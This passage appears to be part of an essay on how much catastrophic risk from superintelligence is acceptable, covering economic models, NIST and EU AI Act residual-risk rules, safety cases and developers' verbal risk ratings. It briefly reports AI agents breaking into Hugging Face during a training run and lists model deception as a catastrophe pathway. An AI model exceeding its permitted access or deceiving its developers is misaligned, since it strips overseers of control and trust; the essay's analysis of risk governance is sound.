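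Jones's model implies a similar conflict between richer and poorer people. If γ is 2, a person with average American consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.7 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth. The limit is about 4 percent for someone with half that consumption and 0.8 percent for someone with twice as much. No single limit would suit all three, so calculating the best level of risk for society does not show that its members would agree to it.

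Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today, which is his largest omission. Suppose that, if humanity survives the launch, a trillion future people will live for 1,400 years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by five percentage points would then save an expected 70 trillion years of their lives. If that reduction required a century's delay, perhaps 20 billion people would miss out on the longer life, losing about 27 trillion years in total. Counting future people would therefore make the delay worthwhile, even though it would be terrible for people alive now.

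In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had planned to analyze future generations too but left them for later work. A critic commenting on the paper's LessWrong post says it assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems" but expects people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the paper's moral assumptions as the whole truth but thinks they may be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he considers abhorrent in present circumstances.

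Governments usually give some weight to future generations, but rarely as much as to living citizens. Even a small weight makes the acceptable risk much lower than Bostrom's 97 percent. The acceptable risk in both models depends on such choices, but neither model can determine which choice a government should make.

### Residual risk in AI rules

Existing AI rules mostly leave it to others to set the limit on tolerable risk. In its voluntary 2023 risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organizations to document residual risk, which is the risk that remains after they apply safety measures, and to compare it with a risk tolerance. NIST does not set that tolerance. It warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, but it also advises organizations to stop developing a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can sufficiently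 manage those risks.

Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. The companies must then judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules, and a 2025 code of practice calls for their developers to define their own criteria for accepting a risk.

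In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) try to define "acceptable" for robots that keep learning after people start using them. Like Yampolskiy, they argue that nobody can fully align such systems with human values, which conflict and change. They therefore accept a version of the zero-risk claim, but do not conclude that nobody should build the robots. They compare the problem to a playground, where children will sometimes fall but designers can use soft ground and avoid great heights.

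They propose that a residual risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

- It is limited. The designers have credible bounds on the harm, taking into account how many people it could affect and whether it could be reversed.
- It is justified. The decision to accept it is defensible in public, considering who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or compensation.
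- The judgment is open to revision. Playground equipment that was once safe may burn children as summers become hotter, so inspectors need to be able to change their minds.

Under the condition about justification, a risk isn't ethically acceptable just because people accept the technology. They may accept it because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. A small risk can also be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or other vulnerable people while someone else receives the benefit.

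A superintelligence that could cause extinction would have trouble meeting any of these conditions, because there would be no credible bound on the harm and nobody could revise the judgment after a catastrophe. Van Lier and colleagues recommend introducing robots gradually, as a social experiment that people can stop, but this works only if people can survive the early failures and the system can't prevent them from stopping the experiment. They also write that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, that would come close to the policy claim, but their three conditions do not show how low the probability would have to be.

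### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the method in 1965. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and links each of those to evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives an example in which the main claim is that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophic outcome. The smaller claims address deception by the model and the help it might give to people making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, developers would have to show what they did during development, at release and afterwards.

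The example illustrates the paper's main criticism, that AI developers tend to write the argument when a model is nearly ready and rely on having found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but they base their confidence mainly on decisions made throughout development, not on the absence of crashes in testing. The paper warns of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

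In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record must be safe. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases for AI also encourage bad reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a properly made safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks from the start.

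In September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines call for structured safety documents before any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to foresee.

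Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process would work. One team member writes the safety argument, and another looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report. The senior research, safety and science leaders who review the argument can each veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically. That rule alone might not have prevented the July break-in, because staff did respond to the June alert and decided to continue.

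OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. Reviewers consider whether the combined safeguards are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access. These procedures make a danger harder to overlook, but the reviewers still have to decide how much risk is too much. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also leaves the acceptable level open, because it equates "safe enough" with not posing an unacceptable risk.

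### Ratings without numbers

AI developers usually describe the remaining risk in words. In 2025 Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not completely negligible". In 2026 it rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". One reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. If the possible harm were human extinction, the expected loss would be 80 million lives on the first reading and 80,000 on the second.

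No leading developer appears to have published a maximum probability of catastrophe it would accept. Their safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. These thresholds are easier to test than a probability of extinction, but a developer can follow such a policy without determining whether the remaining risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

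OpenAI has since proposed that all developers share limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal would reduce the pressure on a cautious company to keep up with its rivals, but it does not specify where the first limit would be or what safeguards would count as adequate.

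One argument against a numerical limit is that a company that promised a risk below one in a million could not demonstrate it by testing, and might be tempted to produce a calculation that gave the desired figure. But a stated limit would let outsiders compare a developer's own estimate with the limits for reactors and aircraft.

### Scientific consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They did not ask for zero risk or a mathematical proof. Unlike the permanent ban Yampolskiy proposes, theirs could end if the evidence and public opinion changed.

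The demand for consensus is clearly unmet, since about half of the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' latest survey put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. What would satisfy that demand is less clear. Scientists could agree that the risk was about one in 10,000 and still disagree about whether that was safe. Their shared estimate could also be wrong, as Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was.

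The demand for public support deals with consent more directly than either economic model does. But a majority in the country building a superintelligence can't consent on behalf of everyone else, and no existing institution could get the agreement of everyone who would bear the risk. Public support could also come from ignorance or a lack of alternatives, as van Lier and colleagues warn. That support would mean more if people first knew how large scientists thought the risk was.
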